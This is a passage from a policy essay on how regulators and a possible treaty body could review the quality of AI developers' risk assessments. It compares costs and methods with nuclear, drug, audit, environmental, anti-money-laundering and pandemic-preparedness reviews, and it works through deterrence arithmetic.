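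This ratio may not hold for AI. A developer can produce a thin assessment in two weeks, and a reviewer might need longer than that to work out what it missed. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) reports the hours its staff spent reviewing past applications, which the designers had spent years preparing.

For environmental impact statements, the available figures cover only the cost of preparing them, not of reviewing them. GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) found that few American agencies tracked this cost. The Department of Energy recorded what it paid contractors, but not its own employees' time. Its average payment was almost five times the median because a few statements cost far more than the rest, including one at $85 million. An AI regulator that budgeted for a typical review could likewise run out of money after reviewing one very difficult model.

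The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer model for a quality review, because its staff reanalyse data from a company's trials instead of relying on the company's summary. FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) puts the total cost of reviewing 76 applications at $290.4 million, or $3.8 million each. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports a somewhat higher application fee, but that fee helps to fund the FDA's drug programme and isn't the price of reviewing one drug.

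The cost of inspecting a financial audit has to be estimated from the PCAOB's budget, which Ho (2025) reports in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a speech by a departing PCAOB board member, cites a projection of 930 inspected audits for 2024. Dividing the budget by the number of audits overstates the cost of an inspection, since the budget also pays for writing standards and punishing auditors.

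The nearest figure for AI is a staffing budget. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and its operations for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, a review by four people over ten weeks would cost about $360,000.

| Work | Doing or reviewing? | Year | Cost or effort | Source |
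|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact statement, contractors only | Doing | 2003–2012 | Median $1.4 million, mean $6.6 million | GAO |
| Environmental impact statement, time taken | Doing | 2012 | Mean 4.6 years | GAO |
| Environmental impact statement, time taken | Doing | 2024 | Median 2.2 years | Council on Environmental Quality |
| NuScale's first design application | Doing | Up to 2020 | Over $500 million and 2 million hours | Canary Media |
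| Reactor design | Reviewing | Six reviews completed by 2025 | 108,000 to 257,104 staff hours; the average, 179,395, costs $57 million at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour | NRC |
| Change to a reactor licence | Reviewing | Completed by 2025 | Average 263 staff hours, or $83,000 at the same rate | NRC |
| New drug | Reviewing | Fiscal 2024 | Average $3.8 million | FDA |
| Fee for a drug application with clinical data | Reviewing | Fiscal 2027 | $4.6 million | RAPS |
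| Inspection of financial audits | Reviewing | 2024 | $384.7 million for a projected 930 audits, or at most $414,000 each | Ho; PCAOB |
| AI audit institute | Neither | 2026 | $13 million for 14 staff over two years | Fortune |

If developers released 20 major models a year and each review cost as much as a drug review, the total would be $76 million. That is about a fifth of the PCAOB's 2026 budget, most of which comes from fees on listed companies and brokers. One review at that price would cost less than 1% of the revenue of a developer just above the state laws' $500 million threshold. If each review cost as much as a reactor review, 20 reviews would cost over $1.1 billion. The shortage of qualified people is probably a tighter limit than money, at least for reviews that cost about as much as a drug review.

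Later reviews of similar products can also take less time. According to Utility Dive, the NRC approved NuScale's second reactor design in under two years, while the first took more than three and a half. Someone reviewing an AI risk assessment who already knows the developer's test questions and scoring program could concentrate on what has changed. But a new model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so the reviewer would still need new test results.

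### Light checks for all, deep reviews for a few

American environmental law already sorts projects by how much study they need. About 95% of the analyses GAO describes are "categorical exclusions", for routine work such as repainting a building. Less than 5% are shorter assessments, which officials may use to decide whether a project needs a full impact statement, and less than 1% are full statements. Before exempting a project in a routine category, officials must check whether "extraordinary circumstances" could make it harmful. At the Department of Energy, an exclusion usually takes a day or two.

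An AI regulator could give every major release a quick check, in which one reviewer confirms that the developer tested the version it released, counted refusals separately, reported margins of error and set its thresholds before seeing the scores. This would be much less work than the lowest assurance level of Brundage and colleagues, which takes weeks to months. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) outlines "minimalist", "more ambitious" and "comprehensive" ways to choose a reviewer, check compliance and disclose the findings. The minimalist options might suit a check of every developer, but even a comprehensive compliance review assesses only whether a developer followed its own framework.

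A deep review would rerun tests, read logs and question staff. Several events should trigger one:

- an incident that the last assessment did not foresee
- a jump in capability, such as a much higher score on an outside test
- a change to the safety framework that loosens a threshold or drops a test
- a gap in the light check that the developer can't explain
- the replacement of an auditor who had criticised the developer

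A developer can avoid some of these triggers by running poor tests. The hypothetical developer with the 200 laboratory questions reported a score far below its threshold, so that report would not have triggered a deep review. The regulator should therefore rely on outside tests where it can and choose some of its deep reviews at random, since random selection works even when everything the developer reports looks reassuring.

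If each release had a 10% chance of being randomly selected for review, a developer with four releases a year would have a 28% chance of going three years without one (0.9¹²). Regulators check large audit firms much more often. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each Big Four firm in its latest round, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). No AI developer releases 64 major models a year, but each assessment contains many tests, and a reviewer could pick some of those at random too.

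### When does honesty pay?

Suppose a developer saves an amount *S* by doing a thin assessment. A deep review happens with probability *p* and, if it happens, catches the fault with probability *d*. The developer is then fined *F*, so the expected fine is *p* × *d* × *F*. If the developer cares only about money, a thorough assessment makes financial sense only when the expected fine is at least *S*.

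Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is $500,000 and *d* is 0.7. With a fine of $1 million, the most Illinois can impose for a first violation, *p* has to be at least 500,000 ÷ (0.7 × 1,000,000), or about 71%. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of yearly revenue, or $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue. With that fine, *p* can be as low as about 0.05%, or one release in 2,100.

But $500,000 covers little more than the cost of the testing itself, and releasing a model a few weeks earlier may be worth far more. If releasing it three weeks early raised the same developer's revenue by 1% during those weeks, the developer would gain about $29 million. A $1 million fine could not deter the developer even if the regulator reviewed every release. With a $1.5 billion fine, *p* would have to be about 2.7% to deter it.

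Even that is optimistic, because regulators don't fine everyone they catch. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in over 300 of the audits it inspected in 2024. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 33 enforcement actions in 2025 that concerned the performance of an audit. The two groups don't match exactly, since cases take time and can start in other ways, but judging by these numbers, perhaps one serious finding in ten leads to a penalty. If an AI regulator penalized the same share, the necessary *p* would rise from 2.7% to about 27%. If its fines were also only a tenth of the maximum, no number of reviews would be enough.

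In Illinois, a weak framework is not in itself a violation, so more reviews would not help unless legislators also made the quality of the assessment a legal duty.

Fines are also the wrong penalty for some developers. A team that sincerely believes in a bad test isn't calculating its chance of being caught, so it needs someone to explain what is wrong with the test. For a developer that wants to save time, a regulator could require a full review before the next release. The delay would offset some of the time saved and be harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

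This calculation also helps decide how deep reviews should be. Suppose a regulator has $3 million to review 20 releases, and a $1 million review catches 80% of thin assessments while a $300,000 review catches 40%. Three expensive reviews would cover 15% of releases, so a thin assessment would have a 12% chance of being caught (15% × 80%). Ten cheaper reviews would cover 50% of releases and raise that chance to 20% (50% × 40%). At some point, though, cheaper reviews catch too little. If a $10,000 check caught only 1% of thin assessments, checking all 20 releases would still catch only 1%.

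Inspections can look wasteful once they start to work. In the speech in PCAOB's records, the board member argues that if rising deficiency rates justified hiring more inspectors, falling rates should justify having fewer. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. At up to $414,000 per inspection, those reviews would have cost as much as $129 million.

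This would be very poor value if inspections only corrected accounts, but they also improved audits that the inspectors never read. In Gujarat, a system that included backchecks led factories to pollute less. If auditors took more care because they expected an inspection, cutting inspections would lower *p* and weaken that incentive. A regulator that wants to save money should first try a small cut and watch what happens in a random sample.

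### AI tools that read assessments

AI tools could make reviews cheaper by reading logs, comparing a report with its evidence and rerunning tests. Nobody seems to have published error rates for tools that check AI risk assessments this way, so any estimate of the savings is a guess. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes when the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used it to read transcripts.

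Tools are safest where a person can check the answer quickly. George Kramer, who questioned the Big Four's sudden improvement, discloses in his CLS Blue Sky Blog article that he used Anthropic's Claude to calculate how likely the improvement was to be chance, then checked the calculations himself. A tool could likewise rerun the 200 laboratory questions with refusals switched off, and a biologist could check a sample of the scoring. Deciding whether those questions are a fair test of the danger is much harder to delegate, because there is no answer key.

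A regulator would need to know what share of wrong claims a checking tool catches and what share of correct claims it flags. In an invented example, a tool checks a set of assessments containing 1,000 factual claims, 50 of which are wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones, or 40 wrong claims and 95 correct ones, so only about 30% of its warnings are justified.

The tool would still be useful. If each claim takes an hour to check at the NRC's hourly rate of $317, checking the 135 flagged claims costs about $43,000, compared with $317,000 for all 1,000. But the 865 claims that the tool passed still include ten wrong ones, and one of those might be the claim that matters most. Reviewers should check a random sample of the passed claims too, although a sample of 100 would probably contain only about one of the ten.

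A regulator could measure a tool's detection rate by planting faults in old assessments, much as it would test red-teamers. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the tool, and keep some of the planted faults secret. Otherwise developers could run the same tool on their drafts and reword a passage until the warning disappeared, without fixing the underlying test. A tool built on the developer's own model would also be risky, because it might miss the same problems as the assessment it was checking.

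### Delaying useful products

The most serious drawback of review may be that people lose benefits while they wait. NEI argues that inefficient reviews work against safety by delaying reactors that are safer than those already running. NEI represents companies that pay for the reviews, but its argument is sound in principle. A long review of an AI model with better safeguards could leave people using an older model that is easier to misuse.

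Environmental reviews can take a long time, but the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, says they are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. GAO mentions funding problems, engineering requirements and local opposition as other causes. This defence works less well for AI because a finished model is ready to sell, so a review that starts when testing ends delays the release by its full length. Even the two-year limit that Congress set for environmental impact statements in 2023 would be too long for AI, because a developer may replace a model within months.

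A regulator can avoid much of the delay by starting early. The FDA accepts some drug applications in parts, a practice called rolling review. A reviewer of an AI risk assessment could likewise examine the list of risks, the test questions, the thresholds and the scoring program while the developer is still training the model, leaving only the results to review afterward.

Regulators can also speed up a review by spending more on it. The FDA aims to finish a priority review in six months instead of ten, and estimates that this raises the cost from $2.8 million to $4.7 million. It has never tracked the cost of priority reviews separately, so it assumes the cost rises in proportion to the speed. Published research supports a range from about 1.5 to 2.4 times the cost of a standard review. AI developers would probably gladly pay an extra $2 million to save four months, if the regulator could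 find the staff.

Many deep reviews need not delay a release. A review can deter thin assessments even if it happens afterwards, as inspections of financial audits do, so the regulator could carry out its randomly chosen reviews after the model is on sale. It should require a review before release when there is a specific reason to worry, such as a jump in dangerous capabilities. Reviewing before release is even more important if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

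Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how large the risk is. Suppose a new model would give its users $100 million a week more in benefits than existing models do, so a two-week review costs $200 million in delay. The review breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 5,000, a change too small for anyone to measure. Someone who puts the original risk at one in a million will reasonably consider the review a waste, because even eliminating the risk would not justify the delay. Someone who puts it at one in a hundred will want the review even if it removes only a small part of the risk.

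## Could a treaty body judge the quality of AI risk assessments?

A national regulator can order a developer to wait two weeks for a review, because the developer has to obey the country's laws. An international body can ask a government for files, publish criticism and report a breach to the other member countries, but no higher authority can compel a government that refuses. The countries where developers train the most capable models could also stay out of the treaty, so its reviewers would probably get only the powers those countries were willing to accept.

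Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle between countries, because test results could reach military rivals as well as developers' competitors. A detailed report on how a model breaks into well-defended networks would be useful to any intelligence service, and some reviewers would be citizens of rival countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through "managed access", which lets the inspected country cover equipment or put away sensitive papers if it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. For AI, reviewers could send sealed test questions to a national laboratory and get back only the scores, but they would have to trust the laboratory to test the right model.

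Governments that approve one another's ratings can bargain over them. A delegate who criticises an ally's regulator may later need that ally's support when the delegate's own country is reviewed.

### One rating for laws and another for results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has worked under these conditions for decades. It and nine regional bodies evaluate about 205 countries and territories and give each two sets of ratings. The technical compliance ratings show whether a country's laws and institutions meet each of FATF's 40 recommendations. The effectiveness ratings show how far the country achieves 11 goals, such as understanding its own risks and convicting money launderers.

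To rate a country's effectiveness, a team of experts from other governments starts with the country's assessment of its risks. If the experts find it unreasonable, they try to reach a common view with the country's officials. If that fails, they explain the disagreement in their report and use their own view of the risks for the rest of the evaluation, according to training slides by Beekarry (2021). They therefore review the quality of a risk assessment, as an AI treaty body would.

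The country then has to show results that fit those risks. Suppose it names drug trafficking as its main source of dirty money. It has a good law and 200 convictions for money laundering, but nearly all of them concern small frauds. The experts could give the law the top grade and still conclude that prosecutors are neglecting the main risk. They visit the country, question officials and use their judgment, rather than a formula, to grade each goal "low", "moderate", "substantial" or "high", depending on how much the country still has to improve. The country can comment on the draft, as FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains, and member governments meet to discuss and adopt the report.

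The table shows the average share of ratings in the top two grades for the 120 countries and territories whose results FATF (2022) reviewed.

| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The gap was especially wide for rules on revealing who really owns a company. About half of the countries had adequate laws, but only 9% applied them effectively. FATF concluded that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws and did not focus on results. The timing of countries' risk assessments suggests the same. In a sample of 59 countries, more than 90% had completed one by the time the experts visited, but nearly two thirds had finished it within the previous year, often too late for officials to have acted on it.

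Part of the gap comes from how FATF calculated it. The technical ratings include improvements that countries made after their evaluations, while the effectiveness ratings date from the original reports. On the recommendation about assessing risk, for example, the share of countries in the top two grades rose from about half to 75% after these updates. The higher effectiveness ratings of FATF's own members are also hard to interpret, because those countries are mostly richer and they run the organisation.

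Recent evaluations still show a gap. Malaysia now has one of the top two grades for all 40 recommendations, according to RegTech Analyst's *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review*. But FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) rates it "substantial" on only six of the 11 goals and "moderate" on the other five. Belgium got "moderate" on nine, according to ACAMS's *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025). For the first seven countries in the new round, 24 of the 42 ratings on the first six goals (57%) were "substantial" or "high", according to FATF (2026) figures updated in May. That looks better than the 43% for members in 2022, but seven countries and six goals are too few to establish a trend.

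FATF cannot easily check whether its effectiveness ratings are right, since nobody knows how much money criminals launder. A country with many convictions may have good prosecutors or a lot of crime. An AI treaty body would have the same problem, since it could not check its judgments of risk assessments against catastrophes that have not happened.

Even so, the ratings have consequences. FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, which can make foreign banks wary of them. By 2022 it had listed more than 80, and more than 60 of those had made the changes it required and left the list. An international body can therefore put pressure on governments without being able to command them. It would probably be harder to put the same pressure on the United States or China, where most leading AI developers are based.

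### Fourteen months for one evaluation

A FATF evaluation takes 14 months and a team of five or six experts, according to the unsigned training page *Mutual Evaluation Report Process*. Belgium's timetable is consistent with that. The experts visited in January and February 2025, and FATF published the report on 16 December. FATF adopted its reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 but scheduled publication for September or October, after a further check for quality and consistency (FATF 2026). The round that began in 2013 had covered only 120 of the 205 countries and territories by the end of 2021.

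A treaty body that worked at this speed could not review each AI model before release. It could instead evaluate national regulators, much as FATF evaluates whether each country's supervisors examine banks properly. It could read a random sample of the regulators' reviews and check whether they had noticed weak tests. It would need to see fewer secrets this way, and its findings would stay useful for longer than a verdict on one model. This would work only in countries whose regulators review the quality of assessments, and the American state laws mostly don't require them to.

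### What the World Court was willing to examine

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has twice considered whether a country properly assessed a project that might harm its neighbour. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina complained about a large pulp mill that Uruguay had allowed the Finnish company Botnia to build on their shared river. *Riscos Ambientais Transfronteiriços e Avaliação de Impacte Ambiental*, in a Portuguese law journal, reprints the relevant passages.

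The court held that international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. But it found no general rule on what the assessment must contain, and left that to each country's own laws or its procedure for authorising the project. The country must still take due care, finish the assessment before the project goes ahead and monitor the effects afterwards.

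The judges did examine some of Argentina's complaints. They found that Botnia had compared four possible sites and given reasons for rejecting three, and that Uruguay had consulted people on both sides of the river. But they would not decide which side had modelled the river correctly. Argentina had measured the current at ten depths and built a three-dimensional model, while Botnia had used a two-dimensional one. The court saw "no need to go into a detailed examination" of whether these methods were valid.

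The court could avoid that question because a joint river commission had already set limits on water quality, and the evidence did not show that the mill had exceeded them. Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI models, so a court that declined to examine a developer's methods would have little else to judge. Two judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, dissented in *Pulp Mills* partly because the court had not appointed its own experts to help with the science.

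Uruguay lost on a different point, because it had not informed and consulted Argentina as their river treaty required. Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, but the court decided that declaring the breach was enough.

In 2015 the court decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. One concerned a road that Costa Rica had begun building along the San Juan River, in places within five metres of the bank. Nicaragua feared that soil from the works would wash into the water. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment and found no significant risk, but the ICJ (2015) noted that it had produced no evidence of one. Costa Rica also relied on a state of emergency, which it had declared only after the work began. Its later studies assessed damage from the parts of the road it had already built. In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the court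 found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the project beforehand but not its substantive environmental duties.

In the other case, Costa Rica argued that Nicaragua's 2006 study of its plan to dredge the river had ignored the effects on wetlands. The judges heard the experts on both sides and concluded that the dredging had never posed a risk of significant harm to Costa Rica. Nicaragua therefore didn't need an environmental impact assessment, and the court had no reason to decide whether its study was good enough.

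That reasoning would be awkward to apply to AI. A government could claim that a new model was too weak to need a full assessment, even though assessing it properly might be the only way to know how dangerous it was. The river cases also took about four years each, and by the time they were decided, the mill and much of the road had been built.

### The high seas treaty

The BBNJ agreement, which protects marine life in waters beyond any country's control, provides more for expert review. It entered into force in January 2026. A country that plans or authorises an activity in these waters must first screen it if it may have more than a minor or passing effect. If there are reasonable grounds to think the activity may cause substantial pollution or other significant harm, the country must carry out a full assessment. The agreement lists the steps of the assessment and the minimum contents of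 the report.

A Scientific and Technical Body can comment on draft reports, and the country in charge of the activity has to consider its comments. If that country decides no assessment is necessary, another member can object, and the body can examine the question and make recommendations. But the country still decides whether to assess the activity and whether to let it go ahead.

The body also has to draft standards or guidelines on questions such as when an activity needs an assessment and what the report should contain. The member countries then decide whether to adopt them. Standards go into annexes, which are easier to amend than the agreement, though a country can opt out of an amendment by objecting. Negotiators therefore agreed on a duty and a procedure and left many of the criteria for later. It is too early to say whether the criteria will be demanding, or whether governments will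 follow the body's advice when it is inconvenient.

### Preparedness scores and the pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) has produced international ratings that can, unusually, be compared with what happened afterwards. Since 2016 it has organised voluntary evaluations of how well countries could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. A country first scores itself in 19 areas, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. A team of outside experts then visits for about a week and agrees with the country's own experts on final scores from 1 to 5.

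The scores did not predict how countries fared against COVID-19. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between the scores and how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries also found no meaningful link between measures of preparedness, including WHO's, and rates of infection or death. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections.

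Poor data may explain part of this result, because richer countries tend to have older populations and count their deaths more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both and found that countries with better scores on a different measure, the Global Health Security Index, did have fewer excess deaths. WHO's scores may also have been accurate about what they measured. An evaluator can confirm that a country has good laboratories but can hardly predict whether its leaders will act on the results. Similarly, an AI treaty body could rate a developer's tests highly without foreseeing that the developer's executives would ignore the results.

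### Criteria that go out of date

A procedural duty to assess risk suits an AI treaty because nobody yet knows the right safety limits. Governments that disagree about how much risk is acceptable might still agree that developers must assess it. But reviewers need criteria to judge whether a developer did this properly, and criteria precise enough for rival governments to check may tie developers to today's methods.

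For example, a treaty might have fixed the budget for simulated cyberattacks at 10 million tokens, the limit the AI Security Institute used before raising it. A developer that tested with that budget would comply with the treaty while underestimating what its models can do, and dozens of governments might have to agree before anyone could change the number.

The treaty could require assessments to match the state of the art, as the EU's code of practice does. The standard would then rise as methods improve, without a new negotiation. But someone has to define the state of the art. If it means what most developers do, the standard will be too low wherever most of them do poor work. The treaty could define it as the best method that any developer or public institute has published, and require anyone who uses a weaker one to explain why. Even then, each government might accept its own developers'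 explanations.

Annexes that expire can be much more specific. An annex might require developers to count refusals separately and test with a minimum budget, and it might lapse after 18 months unless members renew it. Reviewers from rival countries could check such items with little room for argument. But a government that wanted no rules could block the renewal. Keeping the old annex in force as a minimum until members agree on a new one would be safer, though outdated criteria would survive if the talks stalled.

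An expert panel can judge a method that the treaty's drafters did not foresee. It should publish its reasons and any dissent, as courts do, so that outsiders can check its reasoning and later panels can build on it. The Dutch commission on environmental assessment shows that expert advice can influence decisions without being binding, although the commission works within one country, where courts take its advice seriously. An international panel would face more pressure over its membership, and it could have to leave out its most important reasons if they relied on secret evidence.

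The treaty could also require developers to make forecasts that others can score later, as some might for environmental projects. This needs the fewest rules about method, because a developer with poor tests should eventually make poor predictions. It also lets members check the reviewers, as researchers did with WHO's scores. But the results arrive after release, and governments would have to report incidents honestly, even those that embarrassed their own companies.

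Of the four options, only the panel can directly answer whether a particular test could have found a particular danger. The state-of-the-art clause would give the panel a legal basis for criticism, and a short annex would save it from arguing over basic facts. Scored forecasts would show over several years whether the panel's approval was informative.

### Should a treaty check only conformity?

The best case for limiting a treaty to conformity checks is that governments might accept them and reviewers could carry them out. It is hard to bargain over whether a document exists or when it was written, and a reviewer can check both without learning how to build a weapon. The judges found against Costa Rica on almost exactly these grounds, without choosing between rival scientific models. Domestic regulators could meanwhile experiment with different ways of judging quality, and a mistake in one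 country would be easier to correct than one in a treaty. An international body could also do harm by wrongly judging an assessment to be good, because governments and the public might trust its verdict more than a company's own claims.

The best argument against checking only conformity is that governments are good at meeting formal requirements. Between 2012 and 2022, technical compliance as measured by FATF rose from 36% to 76%, while effectiveness remained low. If FATF had rated only laws, Malaysia would look nearly perfect and would have little reason to improve. A conformity check would also fail to give rival countries grounds to trust each other's precautions, which is probably the main purpose of an AI treaty. A government that makes its developers test thoroughly, and perhaps release later, wants to know that its rival's developers are doing the same and not just filing reports.

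The second argument seems stronger, partly because some questions about quality are nearly as easy to check as questions about conformity. A treaty reviewer could learn from the logs alone how the hypothetical developer with the 200 laboratory questions had scored refusals, without seeing any dangerous answers or deciding how much risk is acceptable. The expert panel should judge whether those 200 questions were a fair test of the danger. It should give its reasons but no overall grade, since a grade would be the easiest thing for governments to bargain over.
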